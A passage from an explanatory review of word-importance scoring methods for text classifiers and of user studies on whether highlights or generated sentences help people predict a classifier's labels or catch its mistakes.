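Zafar and colleagues also count it as a failure that the scores passed an erasure test on scrambled classifiers, but an accurate method should give accurate scores for any classifier, including a useless one. With BERT and the film sentences, removing tokens in order of their SHAP scores changed the scrambled classifier's label after 26% of tokens on average, compared with 49% in random order. Zafar and colleagues' advice to run erasure tests on an untrained classifier as well is still sensible, because it shows how much of a good result doesn't depend on what the classifier learned.

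*More Than Words* (2021) repeats both comparisons with scores for whole sentences. With SHAP, sentence scores did better than token scores in most cases, but not on a collection of Wikipedia texts. With integrated gradients, they did better in the first comparison and worse in the second.

### Favourite words and places

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on meaningless texts. In one collection, each text was a random sequence of 20 commas and full stops with a random label, so there was nothing to learn and the classifiers did no better than chance. Across a thousand test sequences, the highest score should therefore have fallen about equally often on each position and each token. The researchers measured how uneven the distribution was on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1, for six scoring methods and ten training runs each of BERT and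 a newer version, ModernBERT.

With ModernBERT, the simple gradient scored 0.66 for position bias because it strongly favoured the first token, while integrated gradients scored 0.16 and LIME scored 0.07. Integrated gradients also tended to prefer full stops to commas. ModernBERT generally led to less position bias than the older BERT, but more bias towards particular tokens.

Kamp and colleagues attribute these preferences to the methods. Some may come from the classifiers instead, because the output of a network trained on random labels might still depend most on the first token. But the six methods disagreed widely when scoring the same classifiers, so a requester who sees scores from only one method can't know which preferences come from the classifier.

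The preferences were weaker in a real task. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise statements about causes, such as sentences with "because", and the classifiers did this almost perfectly. Each test text consisted of three sentences, presented in all six possible orders. If the scores depended only on the words, the same sentence would score highest in every order. With BERT, the last sentence scored highest slightly too often, mainly in texts without a causal statement.

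This is another possible reason why MOXIE scored a full stop at 0.93. Kamp and colleagues didn't test MOXIE, but its developers could train a classifier on random punctuation and see whether full stops still scored highest.

The usual tests of faithfulness would not have exposed the problem. Kamp and colleagues measured how much the classifier's confidence changed when they removed the top token and when they kept only that token. Both changes were close to zero for every method, including the most biased one, because these classifiers barely responded to anything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One is to check that the scores add up to the change in the classifier's output from a baseline. Integrated gradients passes this check by design, but the same property limits what a requester can learn from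 its scores.

### When a score is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who wants to know how a model would respond if one feature of the input changed a little. Would the output rise or fall, for example, or stay the same? The person sees the feature's score but can't run the model. The theorem has three conditions:

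1. The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline. Linear means that if a model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet this condition, but LIME and plain gradients don't.
2. The feature can vary around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.
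3. The model could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Suppose the person uses some rule to decide from the score whether the output will rise or fall. Let $p$ be the rule's chance of being right about a rising model in the worst case, and $q$ its chance of being right about a falling one. The theorem states that

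$$p+q\le 1$$

A coin toss, which is right half the time in both cases, already reaches this limit.

A function of one number shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires the score to be $f(1)-f(0)$.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2-x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| $x-x^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
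| −0.25 up to $x=0.5$, then $x^2-x$ | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The first two functions have the same score, but as the input increases past 1, one rises and the other falls. The first and third behave identically near 1 but have different scores. A score of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect, and a positive score doesn't show that increasing the feature will increase the output. The general proof similarly fixes any behaviour of the function near the input, then changes its slope farther away until the score takes any chosen value. The plain gradient at 1 is +1, −1 and +1 for the three functions, which is correct for small changes.

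The theorem is about the worst case, and the scores may work better on the models that people actually train. If those models were all linear, for example, the scores would give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues also work out an average for a simple family of functions, $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. Under their assumptions about the baseline, the sign of the score is wrong at least 28% of the time but less than half the time, which is poor but better than guessing.

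They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether the scores could show if increasing a feature would raise the output and if the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always about as accurate as guessing. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images, where each feature was a single pixel. They didn't test the methods on text.

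The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, but words are discrete. Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof would work for features with more than a few possible values, and each position in a sentence can hold any of thousands of words. If a review consists of the single word "slow", its integrated-gradients score depends only on the classifier's outputs for "slow" and for no text, so the classifier could give any output for "gripping" without changing that score.

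Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. To detect whether the output ever changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when one feature moves by up to $\delta$, a test with $n$ random trials succeeds with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

Here $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs give a 92% chance of success when checking one word. Checking combinations of words soon takes many more runs. For ten features that may change together, a chance above 90% requires about 20,000.

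### Highlights of known accuracy

To learn how accuracy affects readers, an experimenter has to know the right answer and control how far each highlight departs from it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by replacing the classifier with their own rule. They generated curves of 200 points that wandered up and down at random, then inserted a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random place in each. A peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. The curves already had other peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people had little chance of finding the inserted one unaided.

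A coloured band, made slightly noisy to resemble real importance scores, marked part of each curve. For one group of participants, the band covered exactly the inserted shape. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the shape, and the rest of the band fell on an irrelevant part of the curve.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. They predicted the supposed AI's label for 20 curves, seeing the right answer after each one, and then for 20 more without feedback. The bands were visible throughout. Hase and Bansal's objection that an explanation can give away the label doesn't apply, because the position of the band was unrelated to the class. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

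| Overlap with the true shape | Participants | Labels predicted correctly | Participants who named the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Compared with fully correct highlights, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap and 16.5 points lower at 55%, and both differences were statistically significant. The 8.1-point drop between 85% and 70% overlap was also significant. Between 70% and 55%, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points, the size they had decided in advance would matter.

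The difference between 100% and 85% accuracy was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. A developer therefore can't cite the study as evidence that 85% is good enough. Results among people with fully correct highlights varied more than the researchers had planned for, so this comparison was less precise than they had intended.

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make no difference. The results also fit a simpler account, in which every loss of overlap does the same harm until accuracy reaches chance. Accuracy fell by about 7 points at the first step and 8 at the second, which left it only 4 points above chance, so it couldn't have fallen much further at the last step. The experiment shows roughly where these highlights stopped being useful, but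 not whether their usefulness ends suddenly. Tests at 95%, 90%, 80% and 75% would help settle this.

A band covering 70% of a peak was almost worthless, perhaps because a mostly correct explanation can still suggest the wrong rule. A shifted band cuts off one side of the peak, and what remains may look more like a slope. Many participants did name a trend as the AI's pattern.

### Learners and non-learners

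Few of the people who saw fully correct highlights scored near their group's average of 69%. Of these 51 participants, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. Guessing would produce such a score about once in 170 attempts, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something. Most of the others scored closer to chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate highlights reduced the number of people who learned, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

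Only 12 of the 23 learners correctly named local peaks and valleys as the pattern. Another 9 named something else, and 2 reported no pattern. The hotel experiment had a similar gap between what people could do and what else they seemed to know. Here the gap may partly reflect the difficulty of describing an abstract curve. The two researchers who classified the answers also initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. When the highlights were fully correct, 12 of the 14 people who named the pattern also predicted well. At 85% overlap, only 8 of the 17 who named it did.

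The study doesn't establish why more than half the participants failed when given perfect highlights. Across all groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the curve underneath, so they may not have understood what the colours were for. Some people may also have made little effort, which is hard to check online.

Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the 70% group, whose predictions were barely better than chance, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group given fully correct highlights. These ratings correlated with participants' accuracy only in the latter group, and only modestly (0.28 to 0.43). A requester's feeling of being well informed is therefore weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

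The study supports the common assumption that the accuracy of highlights matters to readers, at least when they have nothing else to rely on. It doesn't show whether an inaccurate highlight is worse than none, because every group saw highlights.

### From curves to sentences

People reading text can nearly always draw on their knowledge of language as well as the highlights. If a highlight marks "was" instead of "slow" in "The plot was slow", most people will guess which word it should have marked. This knowledge can make up for errors that would have made the scores useless with the curves. But it also leads readers to discount a red full stop that did affect the classifier's output. They may therefore tolerate less accurate highlights when the classifier works as they expect, and may gain little from accurate ones when it doesn't.

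The percentages can't be compared directly either, because a 70% overlap, a 70% success rate on an erasure test and the 89.24% reported for MOXIE's student all measure different things. The share of planted tokens that a method finds is closer to overlap, since the right answer is again known. But a method that finds 70% of planted tokens may mark the right word in seven reviews out of ten and miss it completely in the other three, whereas the bands in the experiment were off by the same amount every time. People might learn more from seven fully correct examples than from ten partly correct ones.

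The coloured bands also didn't show which class the highlighted text favoured, so participants had to learn that from the feedback. A reader can guess which class "slow" favours, but for "Chicago" in a hotel review, working out the class is harder than spotting the word. Developers who choose a method purely for its accuracy may make this problem worse, because the score that was best at finding planted tokens in BERT, the length of the gradient, has no sign and so can't show which class a word favours.

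### Adding up the bars

In their experiment on tabular data with five columns, Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared bars that showed a direction with bars that didn't. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's label.

| What participants saw | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars with a direction | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Bars without a direction | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
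| No bars, after practice with directed bars | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| No bars, after practice with undirected bars | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| No bars at any time | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

On the forest and wine data, directed bars did far better than undirected bars, which were not significantly better than no bars.

However, people can often predict the label by adding up the directed bars, without knowing anything about forests or the classifier. This works because LIME and SHAP scores are meant to add up to the classifier's output, apart from a starting value. Once the bars were removed, people's accuracy on the forest data fell from 94.7% to 56.6%, no better than that of people who had never seen any. The evidence that practice with bars had a lasting benefit is also weak, since only one of the six relevant comparisons is significant, for undirected bars on the wine data.

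Interviews with the students help explain the difference between the two kinds of bar. Students with directed bars often simplified their rough sums by looking only at the longest bars or counting the bars on each side. Students with undirected bars reasoned in more varied ways. Some worked out from earlier examples which label each column favoured and then did the same kind of sum. Others looked at the columns with the longest bars and tried to recall a case with similar values in those columns. A few ignored the values and looked for patterns in the bars, deciding for instance that one wine type was the one where acidity mattered more than alcohol.

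Some students gave up on the bars. One tried to predict from them but found that "sometimes it was wrong anyway", and went back to watching a few columns that seemed to matter in general. That is reasonable when a score doesn't show which label it supports, and better accuracy alone wouldn't have changed it.

The researchers estimated how common each approach was among the online participants by writing a small program for each one and checking which program best matched each person's predictions. With undirected bars, 37% to 39% of sessions fitted the summing approach, depending on the dataset, and 18% to 37% fitted the approach based on the longest bars. Another 22% to 35% fitted a program that ignored the bars. Random guessing best matched about 14% of all participants, and the researchers left them out of the comparison.

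People whose predictions matched the summing program were generally the most accurate. This doesn't prove summing made them accurate, because a correct sum usually gives the classifier's label, so anyone who predicted well for another reason would also tend to match the program. The interviews are better evidence that people add up scores.

If requesters do the same with words, the scores need to be suitable for adding, and MOXIE's influence scores are not. For "The plot was slow", a perfect student model of the invented classifier would score the four words +0.24, +0.38, +0.24 and −0.64. These add up to about +0.2, although the classifier labels the sentence negative. The error occurs because the sum includes the intercept four times. Removing the intercept would not fully fix the problem, since no influence score can go below −1. Two fairly positive words could still outweigh one extremely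 negative word in the requester's sum when they don't in the classifier.

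## Catching a classifier's mistakes

A requester who adds up the scores correctly learns only which label the classifier chose, and that label is usually already on the screen. They often need to know whether the label is right. In an error-catching test, useful highlights should lead people to accept more of the right labels and reject more of the wrong ones. Researchers worry most about over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong label.

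### Toxic comments and an unreliable classifier

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested this in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so they first had 54 people rate each of 96 comments. Another 480 people saw 48 comments each and guessed what share of the raters had called each one toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three-quarters, or more. Every guess therefore had a correct answer, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

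The classifier normally put 86% of comments in the right band. The researchers chose many comments that it got wrong, so that participants would have mistakes to catch. They aimed for a set that it would get right half the time, but by the new ratings it was right on only 37.5%. They warned participants that the classifier was "not entirely reliable".

Red highlights, all in the same shade, marked the words that the classifier treated as toxic. Comments it classified as harmless usually had no highlights. One group saw only the most telling passage highlighted. Another saw highlights on keywords that a separate, simpler classifier treated as toxic in any context. Each row of the table covers 80 people.

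| What participants saw with the comment | Correct | Too low | Too high | Agreed with classifier | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and one passage | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 |
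| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

People were no more accurate with any kind of help than without it, and adding highlights to the prediction changed accuracy by 0.1 points. The researchers designed the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, so a gain of that size is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. Keywords from a different model did about as well as the classifier's own highlights, but this comparison is weak because about half the comments had little or no highlighting in any version.

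Highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. Carton and colleagues report percentages for false negatives and false positives. These add up to 100% with the correct answers, so they must be the shares of all guesses that were too low and too high. Compared with people who saw only the comment, those who also saw highlights guessed too low on nearly four more comments out of 48, and too high on about two fewer. Both differences were statistically significant. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the marked words and overlooked toxicity elsewhere. When people could also see the prediction, highlights shifted the errors in the same direction, but not significantly.

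The clearest benefit of highlights was speed. Seeing a prediction added 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because people had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and highlights removed this delay. But if people saved time by thinking less about whether to disagree, the added speed may not help them catch mistakes.

### When agreement looks like help

Participants who saw the prediction agreed with it more often, which made them more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The net effect of such a change depends on how good the classifier is. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and is right on a share $a$ of texts. If a person accepts a share $R$ of its right labels and rejects a share $W$ of its wrong ones, the person's accuracy is

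$$aR+(1-a)W$$

Suppose that without highlights a person accepts 80% of the classifier's right labels and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. If highlights make them 10 percentage points more likely to accept a label, whether it is right or wrong, they will accept 90% of the right labels and reject 50% of the wrong ones.

| Classifier alone | Person without highlights | Person with highlights |
|---|---|---|
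| 84% | 76.8% | 83.6% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 40% | 68.0% | 66.0% |

With the best of these classifiers, highlights raise people's accuracy by almost 7 points, although people become worse at catching mistakes. They would have done slightly better by accepting every label.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier experiments had this problem. When Lai and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 54.6% of the time alone and 74.0% with the classifier's help, while the classifier alone was right 86.3% of the time. Because the classifier was more accurate than people, an explanation that merely persuaded them to agree with it would also have improved their accuracy.

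Accepting a wrong label can still be a sensible decision. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI, even though a researcher would count accepting one of its rare wrong answers as over-reliance. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to ask whether the person and the AI do better together than either does alone.

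### Beer and book reviews

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that people working with a classifier could do better than either alone. They chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which a sentiment classifier was right 84% of the time, about as often as people. About 100 crowdworkers in each condition labelled one of the two sets and learned the right answer after each review. They earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the classifier.

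On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the classifier's label and confidence. When they also saw LIME highlights, they were right 88% of the time. People with the classifier's help were more accurate than the classifier alone, with or without the highlights. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the highlights are unlikely to have added more than about one percentage point.

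The net effect was small because highlights on the words that supported the classifier's label made people more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, though, people with these highlights did about 5% better on the wrong labels than people who saw only the classifier's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and became wary, but elsewhere in the paper they say that people tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier on book reviews. Each set contained only eight wrong labels, so the particular reviews may explain the difference.

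The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both labels, either always or only when the classifier's confidence was below about 89%. The second version made people less likely to follow the classifier when it was unsure, but neither version made them significantly more accurate than seeing the confidence alone. Highlighting phrases that one of the researchers picked by hand didn't help either. On the beer reviews, though, 53% of participants rated these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the classifier's own.

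The confidence figure was hard to beat because most of the mistakes were on reviews where confidence was low. In each set, the least confident half, 25 reviews, contained seven of the eight wrong labels. Someone who read only those reviews could have found the seven mistakes without any word scores.

### Knowing the label and knowing whether it is right

People can learn to predict a classifier, as Hase and Bansal's students tried to do, without learning to catch its mistakes. Suppose the invented film-review classifier is given "The plot was slow to start but unforgettable", and "unforgettable" is not on its list. The sum is the same as for "The plot was slow", so anyone who has memorised the weights can predict the negative label. They have to recognise the sentence as praise to know that the label is wrong, and they could do that without knowing any weights.

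Most readers can't tell on their own whether a hotel review is genuine. They could learn to predict when the classifier will label a review "fake" and still not know whether a guest really wrote it.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument in general terms. It distinguishes the model's label, the true label and whether the two differ. An explanation computed from the model gives information about how the model chooses its label. If the model already uses the text as well as it can, the explanation can't add anything about the true label. The reader has to supply that knowledge, for example by recognising that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

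A reader's own knowledge can also make a wrong label more convincing. In experiments with a simulated AI, Chen, Feng and colleagues found that people agreed with a label more often when its explanation matched their intuitions. A highlight on "slow" would match most people's intuitions about a negative review, even in the sentence where the label is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem for SHAP scores from a toxicity classifier. Insults scored high in toxic comments, but single swear words or political terms sometimes stood out in much the same way in comments wrongly flagged as toxic. A moderator has to read the comment to tell the two cases apart.

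### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it unchecked. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. It reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in mazes of 50 by 50, which take a long time to solve.

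People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check. A route written out as "left, up, right" was no better than no explanation, but when the route turned blue after passing through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Highlights rarely make checking a review this easy. Fok and Weld give the example of a long film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The classifier labels it positive and highlights the praise. The highlight may accurately show what the classifier relied on, but the reader has to read to the end to find the mistake, and by then they have done the whole task themselves. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the task took about 17 seconds per review.

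By contrast, if an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted source, the reader can check the answer without reading the rest. Such explanations can make even a poor AI useful. If someone is right 80% of the time alone and can recognise every correct answer from an AI that is right 10% of the time, their accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed such checking. In the five where it did, people and the AI together did better than either did alone. In the other 24, they did better together in only three, including Bansal and colleagues' sentiment tasks, and they didn't need the explanation to do so. However, the results had already been published when Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed checking. Bansal and colleagues had also listed one of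 the five, a trivia study, among those where the AI would have done better alone.

The effort of checking may also explain the errors in the toxicity experiment. A reader can quickly confirm that a comment is toxic from a highlighted insult, but has to read the whole comment to confirm that it is harmless, even if nothing is highlighted. People who relied on the highlights would therefore tend to miss toxic comments, as Carton and colleagues' participants did.

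Written explanations have had more success with toxicity. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested descriptions of the prejudice a comment implies, with over 450 participants. On toxic comments that were hard to recognise, machine-written descriptions improved results by 2.4% and expert-written ones by 7.2%. Moderators can learn from these descriptions what a comment may mean, which they can't learn from a highlight. The improvement shows that the descriptions help people moderate comments, but not necessarily that they help people reject a classifier's wrong labels.

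A counterfactual score could offer an easy check when a word swap changes the label but shouldn't, as when "straight" replaces "homosexual" in the sentence about a film role. One of the two labels must then be wrong. The requester knows this without studying the classifier, but still has to decide which label is the mistake. Neither Carton and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues gave participants replacement words, so whether people would draw this conclusion is still untested.

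### Text studies since 2025

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 tutors and 48 other people to judge whether short messages were effective praise for a student. GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, labelled the messages and was right on 16 of the 20 in each condition. It also chose which passages to highlight as evidence, so the highlights don't measure what influenced its labels. The table averages the two groups.

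| What participants saw with the message | Correct | Wrong when GPT-4 was wrong | Wrong when GPT-4 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 52.6% | 23.7% |
| Label | 72.3% | 70.8% | 17.0% |
| Label and highlights | 73.5% | 72.4% | 15.0% |
| Label and written reasons | 73.7% | 77.4% | 13.5% |
| All three | 74.9% | 77.9% | 12.1% |

Highlights had no significant effect on either kind of error. Written reasons made people accept more labels, both right and wrong, and no condition matched GPT-4's own 80% accuracy. People without any help also mislabelled more than half of the messages GPT-4 got wrong (first row), so the over-reliance figures partly reflect how hard those messages were. People took roughly twice as long with highlights as with the label alone.

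In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how people check facts in AI-written text with an AI's help. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and label, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since evidence from outside the AI can help people check a claim whatever the AI's reasons were.

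Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on tasks ranging from questions about long passages to detecting deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but only by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong.

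These newer experiments did not use importance scores computed from a classifier, so the two experiments from 2020 still seem to be the most direct evidence on such scores. But Xu and colleagues' results suggest that catching a model's mistakes is getting harder. On their main set of questions, the model was wrong and people were right only 8.9% of the time, which leaves few mistakes for people to correct. The model's confidence was also similar for right and wrong answers, so it did not help people find likely mistakes, unlike the sentiment classifier's confidence on the beer and book reviews.

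## Turning scores into sentences

In most of these experiments, people saw scores as colours, bars or numbers. A customer of Amazon's interpreter could also get them in words. Claim 14 of the patent covers "transforming the at least one score into a textual explanation", and Amazon calls such an explanation more user-friendly in the patent's description. Amazon doesn't describe how to write one, and its example about "couldn't" is brief.

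### What the words add

A program could express the score of −0.46 for "slow" in "The plot was slow" as "Without the word 'slow', the probability of a positive label would be 69% instead of 23%". The sentence adds nothing to the calculation, but a requester can hardly misread it, whereas −0.46 could mean several things. It also gives the direction of the influence, which people who saw bars without a direction had to work out for themselves.

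The program could instead write "The reviewer was bored by the film's slow pace". Many requesters would probably prefer this sentence because it gives a reason. But the invented classifier has only a weight for "slow", and it would apply the same weight in a review of a film about slow dancing. The reason isn't in the score, so the program must have taken it from the review. Although the sentence may well be true of the reviewer, it doesn't explain well how the classifier works.

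### Reasons that readers recognise

The argument for turning scores into sentences is that people don't judge a text one word at a time. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* makes this argument about fake product reviews. Genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so highlighted words can look arbitrary even if they influenced the classifier.

The researchers first interviewed ten people, all with university degrees, who thought aloud while judging reviews. The interviewees tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. They distrusted contradictions, repeated recommendations and very long descriptions.

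Some of these cues are hard to show with highlights. In one review from the study, the writer praises a pair of gloves, claims to have used them for "a couple of months", and later admits to not having used them yet. Highlights could mark both passages, but it takes a sentence to explain that they conflict.

The researchers then used these cues to write a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0. ChatGPT received a review, labelled it real or fake, and explained two or three cues as a person might see them. A second prompt gave ChatGPT this output without the review and asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". ChatGPT never received an importance score. The highlights in the comparison came from a different classifier, so the two explanations in each pair were for decisions made by different systems.

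The researchers also didn't test whether the sentences accurately described ChatGPT's own computation, and they say they did not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. Their prompt asked for the label first and the reasons afterwards, so the written reasons could not have contributed to the label, though they might still be accurate.

At least one of the reasons was poor. Participants had to imagine choosing an e-book, and the review was a garbled story about a camping trip. ChatGPT correctly labelled it fake, but partly because it never mentioned the Kindle's screen or battery life, which a genuine review of a book wouldn't mention either.

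A sentence about a contradiction would certainly have been false for the linear classifier from the hotel-review experiment, which only adds up word weights. It might be true for a neural network, and someone could check by removing the contradiction from the glove review and running the classifier again.

### One preference, six ratings

In the main study, 166 online participants compared the two kinds of explanation side by side for six reviews. They answered on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (sentences much better).

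| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Decision support | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

This is a strong preference, but the first five rows are hardly separate findings. The correlations between these qualities ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, where 1 would mean that people ranked the explanations identically on both. Satisfaction and understandability were the most closely correlated. Participants who liked the sentences seem to have rated them highly on almost everything, a halo effect that the researchers also suggest. Only mental effort was weakly correlated with the other qualities, at 0.21 to 0.35.

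None of the six qualities covered whether an explanation helped participants predict the classifier's output. Participants rated decision support using statements such as "The explanation helped me make a better decision", but the researchers recorded no decisions that they could check for improvement. For understandability, participants judged, among other things, which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, although they could not know how either system had reached its decision.

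The trust ratings have a similar limitation. ChatGPT had labelled all six reviews correctly, so people who believed it were right to do so. The study doesn't show whether equally convincing sentences would have led them to believe a wrong label.

That risk is real, because the sentences appeal to cues that people already believe in, and an explanation that repeats a reader's mistaken beliefs will seem sensible to that reader. In the earlier study of fake hotel reviews, two of three student judges did no better than chance. One of the ten interviewees admitted they had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, and had learned that this was not always so.

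### Sentences written from word scores

One participant asked for a short note beside the highlights to say why they were relevant. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this, and to claim 14, in *Saliency Map Verbalization*. They computed integrated gradients for two BERT classifiers, one for film reviews and one that sorted news articles into four topics. They then turned the scores into sentences in two ways. The first was a program that filled in templates, such as a statement that certain words were the most important. The second was to give GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, the classifier's label and the text with a score after each word, and ask it to explain the label.

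Ten people with a background in computational linguistics saw each text with one kind of explanation and guessed the classifier's label. They also rated how helpful the explanation was and how easy it was to understand, on seven-point scales.

| Explanation | Labels guessed, films | Labels guessed, news | Helpful, films | Helpful, news | Easy, films | Easy, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 79.8% | 4.73 | 5.26 | 4.35 | 5.02 |
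| Template | 87.5% | 79.5% | 4.46 | 4.65 | 4.67 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 77.6% | 5.80 | 5.63 | 5.88 | 5.77 |

GPT-3.5's sentences got the highest ratings for both kinds of text. With them, people guessed more labels correctly on the film reviews but fewer on the news articles. A developer relying on the ratings would have expected an improvement on both. These differences were small, Feldhus and colleagues report no margins of error for them, and nobody did the task without an explanation.

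The improvement on the film reviews may also have come from a hint about the label. Feldhus and colleagues removed the label and similar words from GPT-3.5's sentences, but GPT-3.5 had the label when it wrote them. BERT had mislabelled 20 of the 80 film reviews, and GPT-3.5's sentences cast doubt on 11 of those labels. With only two labels, a reader who learns that the classifier's choice is puzzling can infer that it chose the less obvious one. On the mislabelled reviews, people guessed BERT's label 85% of the time with GPT-3.5's sentences and 74% of the time with heatmaps.

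With four topics, the same hint leaves three to choose from. GPT-3.5's sentences also expressed doubt about only 13 of the 56 mislabelled news articles. On these, people did worse with the sentences (65%) than with heatmaps (70%).

GPT-3.5 also misinterpreted negative scores in more than a quarter of its explanations for film reviews, often by treating evidence against a label as negative sentiment. In one explanation, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". A template can't make these mistakes because it copies the words and follows fixed rules. But people found the templates less helpful than the heatmaps, and templates are only as accurate as the scores they describe.

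### Confidence without accuracy

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, argue that good writing can hide a lack of practical value. They had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, write explanations from SHAP scores for forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The same two models simulated readers in five experiments. The written explanations did not improve accuracy in any experiment, but they raised the simulated readers' reported confidence. A control with uninformative text indicated that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. When the forecasting model received unusual inputs, the written explanations also seemed to make the simulated readers less likely to flag its forecasts as unreliable.

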